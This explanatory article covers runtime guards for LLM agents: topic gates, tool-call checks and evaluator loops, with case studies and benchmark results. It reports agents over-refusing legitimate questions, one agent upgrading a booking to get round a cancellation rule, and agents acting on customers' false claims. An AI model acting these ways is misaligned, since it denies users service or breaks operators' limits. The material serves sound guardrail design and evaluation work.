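# Gates and evaluators as runtime guards for LLM agents: how they are built, what they cost in engineering time, and what they let through

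## What are gates and evaluators, and where do they act in an agent?

Gates and evaluators are checks that run while an AI agent works. An agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a booking database or a payment system. A gate sits at a fixed point in that process and allows or rejects a customer's request, an action the agent proposes, or a finished answer. An evaluator is a model that judges the agent's work against written criteria. Both are guards, which developers also call "guardrails" or "rails".

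Developers use guards against two kinds of failure. Off-topic output falls outside the task the developer set for the agent, even if it is harmless. Erroneous output stays on topic but is false, lacks support in the agent's sources, or breaks the operator's rules.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, shows why the difference matters. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund within days, but did not get it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered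 the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline was not liable for information from its agents, including chatbots, and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

The chatbot was probably not a language model. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* cites an airline spokesperson who said the chatbot was developed before generative AI, though the tribunal heard no evidence about this. The case is therefore not evidence of how often language models make such mistakes, but it does show that a company can be liable for its chatbot's mistakes. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, similarly says that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

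The chatbot's answer was also on topic. A gate that checked only whether the conversation concerned air travel would have passed both the question and the reply. To stop the reply, a guard would have had to compare it with the refund policy. An off-topic answer can be a failure even when it is accurate. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, gives the example of a bank's customer service agent that helps a user bake a chocolate cake. A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with the recipe.

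### One request, four checks

Anthropic's December 2024 developer guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, where the developer's code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where the model chooses each step and the tool for it. Developers can't list in advance everything an agent will do, so they place guards at the points important traffic must pass through: where requests come in, where tools run, and where answers go out.

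Suppose an airline runs a support agent with three tools, which search the policy pages, look up bookings and issue refunds. The airline's policy bars bereavement refunds after travel. The day after flying, a customer writes that their grandmother has died and asks for a refund of the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare.

The message first reaches the input gate, typically a classifier or a small prompted model, which checks whether the request concerns the airline's business and lets this one through. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives an example of a rejected request, in which a customer asks a support agent to solve 2x + 3 = 11 and a gate that looks for maths homework stops the run. The developer can make the agent wait for the gate's result or run both at once, which saves time but means the agent may start work on a request that the gate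 then rejects.

Our airline agent now searches the policy, looks up the booking, and proposes a call to the refund tool with a booking number and an amount of $300. A tool-call gate intercepts the proposal before the tool runs. It can check that the call is well-formed, meaning that the booking number has the right number of characters and the amount is a number. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions against formal rules, separates this check from whether the call is permitted, which may depend on the state of the database, the agent's earlier actions, or what the user has seen. The $300 refund is well-formed, but it is forbidden because the booking record shows that the flight has left. A few lines of code that compare two dates are enough to stop the payment.

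A gate that checks refunds has to sit on the refund tool. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guards run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guards run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a specialist agent in the middle of the chain issues a refund, neither guard checks it. According to OpenAI, a guard on the refund tool runs every time the tool is called.

After the refund is refused, the agent drafts a reply that repeats Air Canada's error, telling the customer that they may apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of booking. An evaluator receives the draft, the policy page that the agent retrieved, and a criterion such as "every statement about refunds must have support in the policy". It finds no support for the 90 days and returns the draft with that reason. The second draft states the rule correctly. Developers can also place an evaluator earlier, to judge a proposed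 action before the tool runs.

The output gate is the last check before the customer sees anything. It might mask a passport number or hold back a reply that promises compensation. An evaluator model can also produce the output gate's verdict, and in a small system the two are often one component. The airline's evaluator feeds its judgement back into the agent's work, whereas the output gate only determines whether the text goes out.

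Some toolkits also place guards at other points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists guards on retrieval, which filter documents before the model reads them. The airline might well want one, because if its search tool returned last year's policy page, an evaluator that compared the draft with that page would approve an outdated answer.

### What happens after a bad verdict

A guard that finds a fault can block the item and do nothing else. That may be all the airline needs for a forbidden payment, but a customer whose question is blocked will want a response. The usual minimum is a fixed reply, such as a sentence explaining that the agent can help only with flights and bookings. Because the reply is written in advance, it can't introduce a new mistake, but it also doesn't help a customer whose question was legitimate.

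Some guards repair the item instead. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input guard can mask sensitive data or rephrase a request before the model reads it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a guard that does the same to tool calls, replacing a raw identifier with a stand-in. The agent then continues as if it had written the new version itself. This avoids another round of drafting, but because the agent isn't told about the change, a faulty rewriting rule can introduce an error that the agent has no reason to correct.

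Sending the item back with an explanation gives the agent a chance to correct it. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, includes a guard that labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. When the guard blocks an action, it gives a short reason, and the agent may revise its proposal a fixed number of times. If the guard approves none of the attempts, the run ends and counts as a failure. Without a limit on revisions, the agent and guard could repeat this exchange indefinitely at the operator's expense.

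The remaining option is to refer the decision to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool-call guard that first returns specific feedback, for instance that a call lacks a user's identity number. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, who receives the full history and the guard's earlier comments. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer require approval for a given tool from the start. The run then pauses before an action such as cancelling an order, and the software can store its state until someone approves or rejects the action, which may be much later.

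A guard can also fail to return a decision, for example when a model call times out or a reviewer never answers. The developer has to choose in advance whether the item then passes (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed). OpenAI advises failing closed for agents that do security work, where a wrong action can damage other people's systems. An airline might reasonably fail closed on refunds but fail open on answers about baggage sizes.

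### Two patterns and a toolkit

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's guide, which describes two arrangements that developers still use. The first is a prompt chain, in which the developer splits a task into fixed steps and each model call works on the result of the previous one. Between steps, the developer can insert a coded check, which the guide's diagram labels a "gate". For example, one call writes the outline of a document, and a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria before another call writes the document. A bad outline then wastes only the short call that produced it.

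The second is the evaluator-optimizer loop. One model call produces a response, another criticises it, and the first tries again. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the guide, highlights Anthropic's sample code for this loop, in which one prompt has the model write a program and another has it review the program, repeating until the review finds no problems. Anthropic gives two signs that a task, such as literary translation, suits the loop: a person's comments would measurably improve the model's answers, and a model can produce such comments.

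Anthropic has since given more specific advice on when to use the loop and when to stop it. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) tells developers to set a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds before they start, because an evaluator can keep finding small faults long after the work has stopped improving. It advises against the loop where users expect an immediate response or where the criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently. It also recommends using an ordinary program for any check that one can do. In the airline's case, code would check the flight date and an evaluator would check the wording of the reply.

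Ready-made guards predate both guides. NVIDIA researchers Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the model and applies rules the developer has written. It turns each message into a short standard description, such as "ask about refunds", looks up the step the developer has defined for that description, and has the model write a matching reply. Other rules check inputs and outputs, including whether a source text supports the answer. In the early version, the chain of model calls took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a single unguarded call. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. It is still in use, and NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common kinds.

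### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard can err by letting a bad item through (a miss, or false negative) or by stopping a good one (a false block, or false positive). The table gives invented counts for a guard that checks 1,000 draft answers, of which 100 are bad.

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Good answers | 45 (false blocks) | 855 | 900 |
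| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the guard blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are bad, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The guard cuts the proportion of bad answers among those that reach customers from 10% to about 2.3% (20 out of 875), but it also blocks 5% of the good ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a guard works. The guard in the table gives the right verdict 93.5% of the time, but a guard that never blocked anything would score 90%.

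Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the airline improves its agent until only 10 answers in 1,000 are bad, and keeps the same guard. The guard now catches 8 of them and wrongly stops about 50 good answers, so its precision falls to roughly 14%. A test set in which half the items are bad will therefore overstate the precision a guard will have with a mostly reliable agent.

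### Why the prompt is not enough

Every agent already has instructions, which the developer writes in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the conversation starts. The airline could write there that the agent must never grant a bereavement refund after travel. This takes little work and it helps, but the model has to obey the instruction while also keeping track of the customer, the booking and the policy. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompting as lowering the base rate of violations, whereas access control removes whole categories of action. For example, an agent with no refund tool cannot issue a refund, whatever it writes.

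Separating screening from answering may help in itself. Anthropic reports that having one model call answer the user while another screens the request tends to work better than having a single call do both, though its guide gives no figures.

Naik and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. About a third of the scenarios deliberately included missing data, error messages or, in some cases, planted instructions. The best combination of model and software got only 74.8% of the scenarios right. They also compared a defence written into the system prompt with three guards on the agent's tool calls. The guards did better with all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, and recovered 19.9% of the failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

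That is a real gain for very few false blocks, but about four in five failures remain. The comparison covers only one prompt-based defence, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. Most of the team works for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the benchmark. The recovery figure is also not quite the same as recall, because the agent may still fail to find the right call after a guard catches a faulty one.

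A gate that only checks each proposed tool call for errors can't detect when the agent leaves out a call that the task requires. Naik and colleagues found that 52–57% of failures in the stronger models came from such omissions, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. One of their three guards therefore compares the agent's plan with the tools the task seems to need.

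A guard outside the model can still lack the context it needs to judge an output. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a content filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent had read confidential data from a restricted database before sending it. The airline's output gate has the same problem with a message telling the customer that a refund is on its way. The message is polite, on topic and contains nothing to mask, but it is true only if the refund call went through. The gate can check that only if the developer has given it the record of the agent's tool calls.

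## How does a gate recognise an off-topic request, and how often is it wrong?

A topic gate compares each request with a description of the agent's task. That description can be the documents the agent searches, a sentence or two from the developer, the agent's whole system prompt, or a few hundred example questions. Each suits a different method of comparison. Most methods produce a score, and the developer sets the cut-off at which the gate blocks a request. A stricter cut-off catches more off-topic requests but also blocks more on-topic ones.

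### Measuring similarity

The simplest method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a small model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The fraction lies between −1 and 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

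*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks off-topic questions to an assistant for engineers working with European train-control specifications. The assistant first retrieves the passages that best match the question. The gate then averages the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, and blocks the question if the average is below 0.3. After the model writes an answer, a second check compares the answer with the same passages and blocks it if the similarity is below 0.5. The team chose both thresholds after testing.

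The gate is based on the assumption that a question is probably not about railways if the specifications contain nothing close to it. But a poor search can also trigger the gate. Russo and colleagues regard this as useful, and it may well prevent some wrong answers, but it also causes false blocks. Suppose the assistant retrieves three passages, one of which answers an engineer's question and scores 0.60, while the other two are irrelevant and score 0.15 and 0.10. The average is 0.28, so the gate blocks a question that the assistant could have answered.

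This seems to have happened in practice. Five testers tried the first version on 108 questions and reported that the block message sometimes appeared unnecessarily. The team then added keyword search to the embedding search and changed the model's prompt, and the testers found that the message worked better in the next round. These findings are the testers' impressions, with no count of false blocks.

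The check on the answer can catch one that is off-topic, but it can miss one that is false, because a sentence and its denial use nearly the same words and usually get similar embeddings. Air Canada's false statement about bereavement refunds would probably have scored as similar to the airline's real policy.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A developer can also describe the permitted topics in a prompt and ask a language model whether a request fits. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) gives an example in which the gate is a model prompted to reply "allowed" if a message is about cats or dogs and "not_allowed" otherwise. The program sends the customer's message to the gate and the main model at the same time. If the gate replies "not_allowed", the program cancels the main call and returns a fixed sentence that it can only talk about cats and dogs. Otherwise, it waits for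 the main model's answer and passes it on. In the demonstration, the gate blocks a request to talk about horses and allows a question about dog breeds for people who like cats.

The sample code blocks a request only if the model's reply is exactly "not_allowed". Any other reply, such as "Not allowed." or "not_allowed" followed by an explanation, lets the request through, so a developer who copies the example gets a gate that fails open. Passing a request only when the reply is exactly "allowed" would make the gate fail closed.

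The same example has an output gate, which scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it recommends particular breeds and blocks anything that scores 3 or more. OpenAI tests both gates with a question about advice for a new dog owner, which should pass. The topic gate passes it, but the output gate gives the answer a 3 and blocks it. The printed results leave out the blocked answer, so the cause may be a breed name in the text or a harsh score. Either way, the cut-off was wrong for this question. OpenAI advises building a set of test cases and counting both kinds of mistake before choosing a cut-off.

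OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a later packaged version of the topic gate, replaces the two-word reply with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer supplies a model, a written scope and a cut-off, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. The sample scope is customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions.

### Training a classifier on pairs of prompts

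A prompted gate adds a language model call to every request. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), of Singapore's Government Technology Agency and the National University of Singapore, trained much smaller models for the task. They wanted a gate that would work before a new product had any users, when there were no real questions to learn from.

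The team trained the classifier on pairs of an agent's system prompt and a user's message, each labelled by whether the message is off-topic for that agent. The classifier learns to judge whether a message fits a given description, so a developer can use it with a new agent's system prompt without retraining it. The team used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic. They varied the subject, style and length, and included difficult cases such as very short messages and messages in other languages. The experiments used a small part of this collection.

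The team tried two designs. One embeds the system prompt and the message separately, then compares the embeddings with a few extra trained layers. The other reads both texts as a single sequence, so it can relate individual words in the message to individual words in the system prompt. The table compares both designs with simpler methods on 17,201 invented pairs kept out of training.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
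|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the two texts | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Closest match among six stored examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a verdict | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Trained classifier, texts read separately | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Trained classifier, texts read together | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic messages, partly because of where the cut-off was set. A stricter cut-off would have caught more of them but also wrongly blocked more on-topic messages. The similarity scores put a randomly chosen off-topic message and a randomly chosen on-topic one in the right order 89% of the time.

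The prompted model did almost as well as the trained classifiers, whose main advantages were fewer false blocks and speed. Each classifier took about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest graphics card. The design that reads the texts together also gave well-calibrated scores, meaning that messages were off-topic about as often as their scores implied, which makes a cut-off easier to choose. The agency has used the gate internally since September 2024, typically with cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6.

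These results are excellent, but the test was easy. A language model wrote all the messages, and when asked for an off-topic one it may produce something as obvious as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program. Real users ask about things just outside an agent's task, often without knowing where the boundary is. Chua and colleagues found similar results on pairs that other language models wrote, but they acknowledge that real use might differ considerably. Also, half the test messages were off-topic, which makes precision higher than it would be if off-topic messages were rarer.

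### Tuning a small model for one product

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of the bank JPMorgan Chase tested topic gates on real questions. Their gate protects a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model with about one billion parameters, for this one product instead of using a general classifier.

The bank had plenty of ordinary questions from users but few off-topic ones. The team took 250 harmless questions from the chatbot's records and used a language model, the generator, to generate 250 off-topic ones from a written definition of the topic. A second model, the discriminator, then received a real question and a generated one, predicted which was which, and gave reasons. A third model, the optimizer, rewrote the generator's prompt to remove whatever had helped the discriminator identify the generated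 questions and keep whatever had led it to the wrong answer. The cycle repeated until the optimizer found little left to improve or a fixed number of rounds had passed.

The off-topic examples need to be realistic because they were all invented, while every on-topic example in the training set was real. If the two differed in style, the small model could learn to detect invented text instead of off-topic text. The discriminator also picked up the wrong distinction when the team let the cycle rewrite its prompt too. It began sorting questions into safe and harmful instead of real and invented, so the team kept its prompt fixed.

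For the test, Lakara and colleagues used only real questions that people had labelled, 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. They report accuracy and macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with off-topic questions as the target and one with on-topic questions as the target, so the rarer kind of question counts as much as the more common kind.

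A gate that never blocks anything would be right about all 154 on-topic questions and wrong about all 46 off-topic ones, so its accuracy would be 77% (154/200). Its F1 would be 0.87 for on-topic questions (precision 0.77, recall 1) and 0 for off-topic questions, because it catches none. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.44.

The last two columns of the table, which don't appear in the paper, are rough counts of the questions each gate caught and blocked. They can be calculated from the scores because only a few combinations of whole numbers fit a given pair of scores.

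| Gate | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic questions caught (of 46) | Proper questions blocked (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, tuned | 0.66 | 0.76 | about 22 | about 24 |
| Nomic embedding model, tuned | 0.54 | 0.73 | about 9 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 | about 2 | about 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untuned | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| A gate that never blocks | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

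The untuned small model has the highest accuracy of the four real gates, but it scores the same as a gate that blocks nothing. GPT-5.2 is hardly better. The tuned model is clearly the best, but it misses about half of the off-topic questions, and about half of the questions it blocks are on-topic. It blocks roughly one in six on-topic questions.

The discriminator and optimizer account for much of the gain. The same small model had a macro F1 of only 0.45 when trained on off-topic questions from a single pass of the generator.

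GPT-5.2's poor result is surprising, since a much weaker model caught 99% of off-topic messages in the Singapore test. The off-topic questions in the bank's records were probably closer to the product than invented ones would be. The labels may also reflect distinctions that the written definition didn't spell out, and only a tuned model can learn those from examples. The prompt is another possible cause, because Lakara and colleagues had another language model write it to avoid favouring either side through careful wording. A developer who refined it against real mistakes might get much better results. The test covered one product with 200 questions, and the team was testing its own method, so the result can't settle whether tuned gates beat prompted ones in general, but it does show that a strong model with a plausible prompt can be nearly useless as a topic gate.

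### How well agents keep to their task without a gate

Many developers use no separate gate and instead tell the agent in its system prompt what to refuse. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works, using system prompts written for 21 agents, such as a banking helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out the agent's role, what it was and was not allowed to do, a standard reply for requests outside its scope, and examples of good answers and refusals.

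Every agent then received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones. GPT-5 drafted the on-topic questions in English, and three people checked them. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, law and nutrition. The table gives the average over the 21 agents for a selection of models, with parameter counts in billions in brackets.

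| Model | Off-topic questions accepted | Proper questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Mistral (24) | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 30.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 74.5% | 0.5% |

The best models of 2025 were good at both refusing off-topic requests and answering legitimate ones. Most of the smaller models did badly at one or the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything, while GPT-4o mini refused a third of the requests it should have answered. GPT-4o mini let through fewer off-topic requests than Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer who measured only that rate would have preferred it.

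Letting a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect on how often it refused the off-topic questions. Reasoning lowered the refusal rate of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 from 97% to 38%, but raised that of the 30-billion version from 82% to almost 100%.

These figures are closer to a best case than to what a business should expect, because an exam question put to a banking agent is about as plainly off-topic as a request can be. Most models accepted far more of the questions when Lei and colleagues reworded them to look like part of the agent's job. The team considers a high score necessary for a dependable agent, but not sufficient. All the models in the table now have successors. GPT-5.2, the newest model either team tested, did poorly on the bank's questions, so newer models' success with obvious cases may not carry over to borderline ones.

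The team also tried adding a reminder after the user's message. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. This worked very well for Llama-3.3, cutting the share of off-topic questions it accepted from 30.3% to 1.6% while raising the share of proper questions it refused only from 0.4% to 1.7%. GPT-5 had little room to improve and changed little. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the reminder cut the share of off-topic questions accepted from 1.1% to zero but raised the share of proper questions refused from 3.3% to 43.4%.

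Another reminder was an instruction to rewrite the question in its shortest form and respond to that version. This helped most models, but it made Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters more likely to answer both proper and off-topic questions. The reminders take almost no effort to add, so they are worth trying if the developer also tests them with proper questions in every language the agent serves. In Hindi, the first reminder raised Mistral's refusal rate for proper questions from 33% to 81%.

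### Where the topic ends

Some of the mistakes start with the developer's description of the task. Lei and colleagues divided each system prompt into eight parts and tested the agents with only the first part, then the first two, and so on. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of the off-topic questions with one part, 85% with six and 71% with all eight. Mistral refused most off-topic questions from the start, but as its prompt grew, the share of proper questions it answered fell from 91% to 72%. A fuller description generally helped the agents recognise off-topic questions, but adding more text could also make them miss some of those questions or refuse proper ones.

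Even a long description can also leave the boundary unclear. Suppose the airline writes that its agent handles "travel with our airline". That could include visa rules, hotels near the airport, or the weather in Lisbon next week. Two employees labelling test questions would disagree about some of these, and a gate can't be more consistent than the definition behind it. Listing neighbouring subjects and saying which are allowed would probably help more than another paragraph about the agent's purpose. Chua and colleagues note that the idea of an off-topic request loses most of its meaning for an agent meant to chat about anything.

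Messages that mix on-topic and off-topic requests are hard to handle even when the definition of off-topic is clear. A customer might ask to move a flight to Friday and for help with a poem to read at the funeral. If the gate can only allow or reject the whole message, blocking it stops the customer from changing the flight, and passing it means the agent may write the poem. If the gate uses embeddings, the flight request can raise the score enough for the whole message to pass. A developer can have a model split the message into separate requests and check each one, which adds a step and some delay. Or the input gate can pass any message that contains a proper request and leave the output gate to stop off-topic answers. This may let through an occasional poem, but for an airline that is surely a smaller problem than blocking a flight change.

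### Long conversations and short replies

An agent that starts on topic may drift off it as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated long conversations in which a user set constraints on the model's answers, using constraints taken from real conversations. Even with a single constraint, models followed it less accurately as the conversation went on, with drops of more than 11%. When the user added or replaced constraints along the way, accuracy fell by more than 9%. These constraints came from the user, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models keep to a developer's limits on topic.

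Lei and colleagues found a similar effect with off-topic requests. After several proper questions, four of the five models they tested on the banking helper became more likely to answer an off-topic one, while Qwen-3 held steady. Having already answered an off-topic question could have a larger effect. In a test with a human resources helper, the team gave each model a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, and then a plain one. Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of the plain questions when they came first, but only 53% when they came after a disguised one. Gemma-3 and Mistral hardly changed.

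A separate gate can avoid this by ignoring earlier messages, so that it treats a message the same way wherever it comes in the conversation. OpenAI mentions customers whose gates consider only the latest message, so that a long exchange doesn't confuse the model behind the gate.

People often write messages that depend on earlier ones. After a question about changing a flight, an airline's customer may write "and for my wife?", which has no topic when read alone. *DQA* (2026), which describes an assistant for company IT support, gives the example of a user who replies "still broken". Searching with that phrase alone tends to find documents about generic faults. A gate that relied on document search, as the railway assistant's does, would then compare the message with the wrong documents.

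The usual remedy is to rewrite the message before checking it. In *DQA*, a model fills in missing references using the conversation and the system's current theory of what is wrong. Similarly, when a user asks the railway assistant what the previously mentioned adaptation layer is, the assistant rewrites the question to name the layer and ask how it helps reconcile two data transmission standards. Russo and colleagues added this step after testers found that answers got worse after about three exchanges. The testers then reported that the assistant handled longer conversations better, but the team had changed the search at the same time, so it is unclear how much the rewriting contributed.

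Rewriting gives the gate the context it needs in a single sentence, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation. But the rewriting model, which is meant to connect vague messages to the current subject, may do the same to a message that changes the subject. If a customer who has been asking about hand baggage writes "what about chocolate cake?", the model will probably rewrite this as a question about whether cake is allowed on board. That is a reasonable interpretation, but if the customer wanted a recipe, the gate has approved a question the customer didn't ask. Keeping the original message alongside the rewritten one would at least let the developer find such cases later.

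### Proper questions with a forbidden word

Topic gates also block legitimate questions that resemble forbidden ones. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) reports this problem in an assistant that answers questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The assistant explains the rules and cites the documents behind them, but it mustn't recommend courses, speculate about how a petition will turn out, or handle personal data. A gate detects and refuses requests for any of these before the system searches for anything.

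Some valid questions contain a term that triggers the gate. For example, a student might ask whether a course their adviser recommended can count towards two degrees. The question is about a rule, but the word "recommended" makes it look like a request for a recommendation. If the system only refuses, the student won't know what to change.

Torkian and Zhou left the gate as strict as it was and added a step that runs only after a refusal. When the gate rejects a question as out of scope, the system picks out the words that relate to university policy and searches the published documents for them. If it finds a match, it offers one or more rephrased questions that the documents can answer, which the student can submit with a click. In the example, the student might see "Can one course count towards two degrees?" The search and rephrasing add about 150 milliseconds. This is more useful than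 a fixed apology, and it avoids the risk of loosening the gate for everyone. It doesn't help when the search finds nothing, and a student whose question was in scope still has to take an extra step.

In a test with 30 questions, the system refused 12 of 14 forbidden requests and answered 14 of 15 proper ones. One refusal in 15 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 30%, so the test gives little indication of how often students would meet a false block. It is even weaker evidence about off-topic requests in the ordinary sense, because only one question fell outside the documents' subject matter. The system refused that question without the gate, as it does whenever the search finds no passage above its similarity cut-off. The cut-off was 0.15, half the railway assistant's cut-off for a question, though the railway gate averages over several passages. Each team had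 to find its own cut-off by trial, since similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the documents.

Torkian and Zhou haven't yet tested the suggestions with users, but they plan to measure how often students click on them. The university could also use those clicks to keep a running estimate of how many proper questions its gate rejects.

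## What can coded checks on an agent's actions prevent?

A topic gate should pass a customer's request to cancel a flight, whether or not the airline's rules allow the cancellation. Enforcing those rules takes a gate on the cancellation tool, which can be ordinary code if the rules depend only on facts in the booking database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function:

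g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate takes the tool name and arguments from the agent's proposed call, for example "cancel reservation" with a booking number, and looks up everything else in the database. It changes nothing and calls no model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same facts. If there are several gates, they run in order. The first one to reject the call stops it, and the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result.

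### One cancellation check, line by line

Much of the evidence on coded gates comes from the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. The agent has the airline's policy in its system prompt and tools that read and change a database of bookings. *τ-bench* (2024), which describes the benchmark's first version, gives the cancellation rules. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business class customers can always cancel, but economy customers need insurance that covers their reason. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent can't cancel it and must transfer the customer. A simplified gate for these rules might look like this:

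```
1   def check_cancellation(tool, args, db):
2       if tool != "cancel_reservation":
3           return allow()
4       trip = db.find_reservation(args["reservation_id"])
5       if any(f.flown for f in trip.flights):
6           return reject("The customer has already flown part of this trip.")
7       if db.now - trip.booked_at <= 24 * HOUR:
8           return allow()
9       if any(f.cancelled_by_airline for f in trip.flights):
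10          return allow()
11      if trip.cabin == "business" or trip.has_insurance:
12          return allow()
13      return reject("Booked over 24 hours ago, not business class, no insurance.")
```

Lines 2 and 3 allow calls to all other tools. Line 4 fetches the booking. The check for flown flights comes next because it overrides the other rules, so even a business class customer can't cancel halfway through a trip. Lines 7 to 12 cover the ways a booking can qualify for cancellation, and line 13 rejects the rest.

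Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket three days ago but tells the agent it was this morning. The agent may believe this, but the gate reads the booking time and rejects the call. In a similar task from the benchmark, where a customer gives a false time, Reddy and colleagues found that agents with gates acted correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most 1 of 16.

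Line 11 is looser than the policy because it accepts any insured booking, whatever the reason for cancelling. The customer gives the reason in conversation, and the database doesn't contain it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) encodes the stricter rule, which accepts only health or weather as a reason. According to *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), that system's airline rules search the customer's messages for listed keywords, which fails when people phrase things differently.

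The same line also leaves a possible loophole. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full marks, while *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) report in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that the benchmark's own reference solution to this task makes the same upgrade. An airline that objects to the upgrade would need to add a rule against it.

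If a gate crashes, for example because a booking has no date, Reddy and colleagues' version fails open, meaning it allows the call, so that a bug doesn't block good calls. *LEANGUARD* fails closed, so missing data can never cause it to allow a call.

### Why a forbidden change can look like success

The benchmark needs such gates because its tools don't enforce the policy. The cancellation tool may check that the booking exists and then mark it as cancelled. The policy in *τ-bench* includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent". If the agent overlooks a rule, the tool cancels a booking that should have been kept and returns its usual result, and the agent tells the customer that the cancellation went through. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong state, meaning that the database is wrong but nothing in the record of the run looks like a failure.

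A tool that enforces its own rules would return an error when a call breaks one and leave the database unchanged. The agent could then try something else, and the operator could count the errors. If the tool instead makes the wrong change without an error, neither has any sign that something needs correcting.

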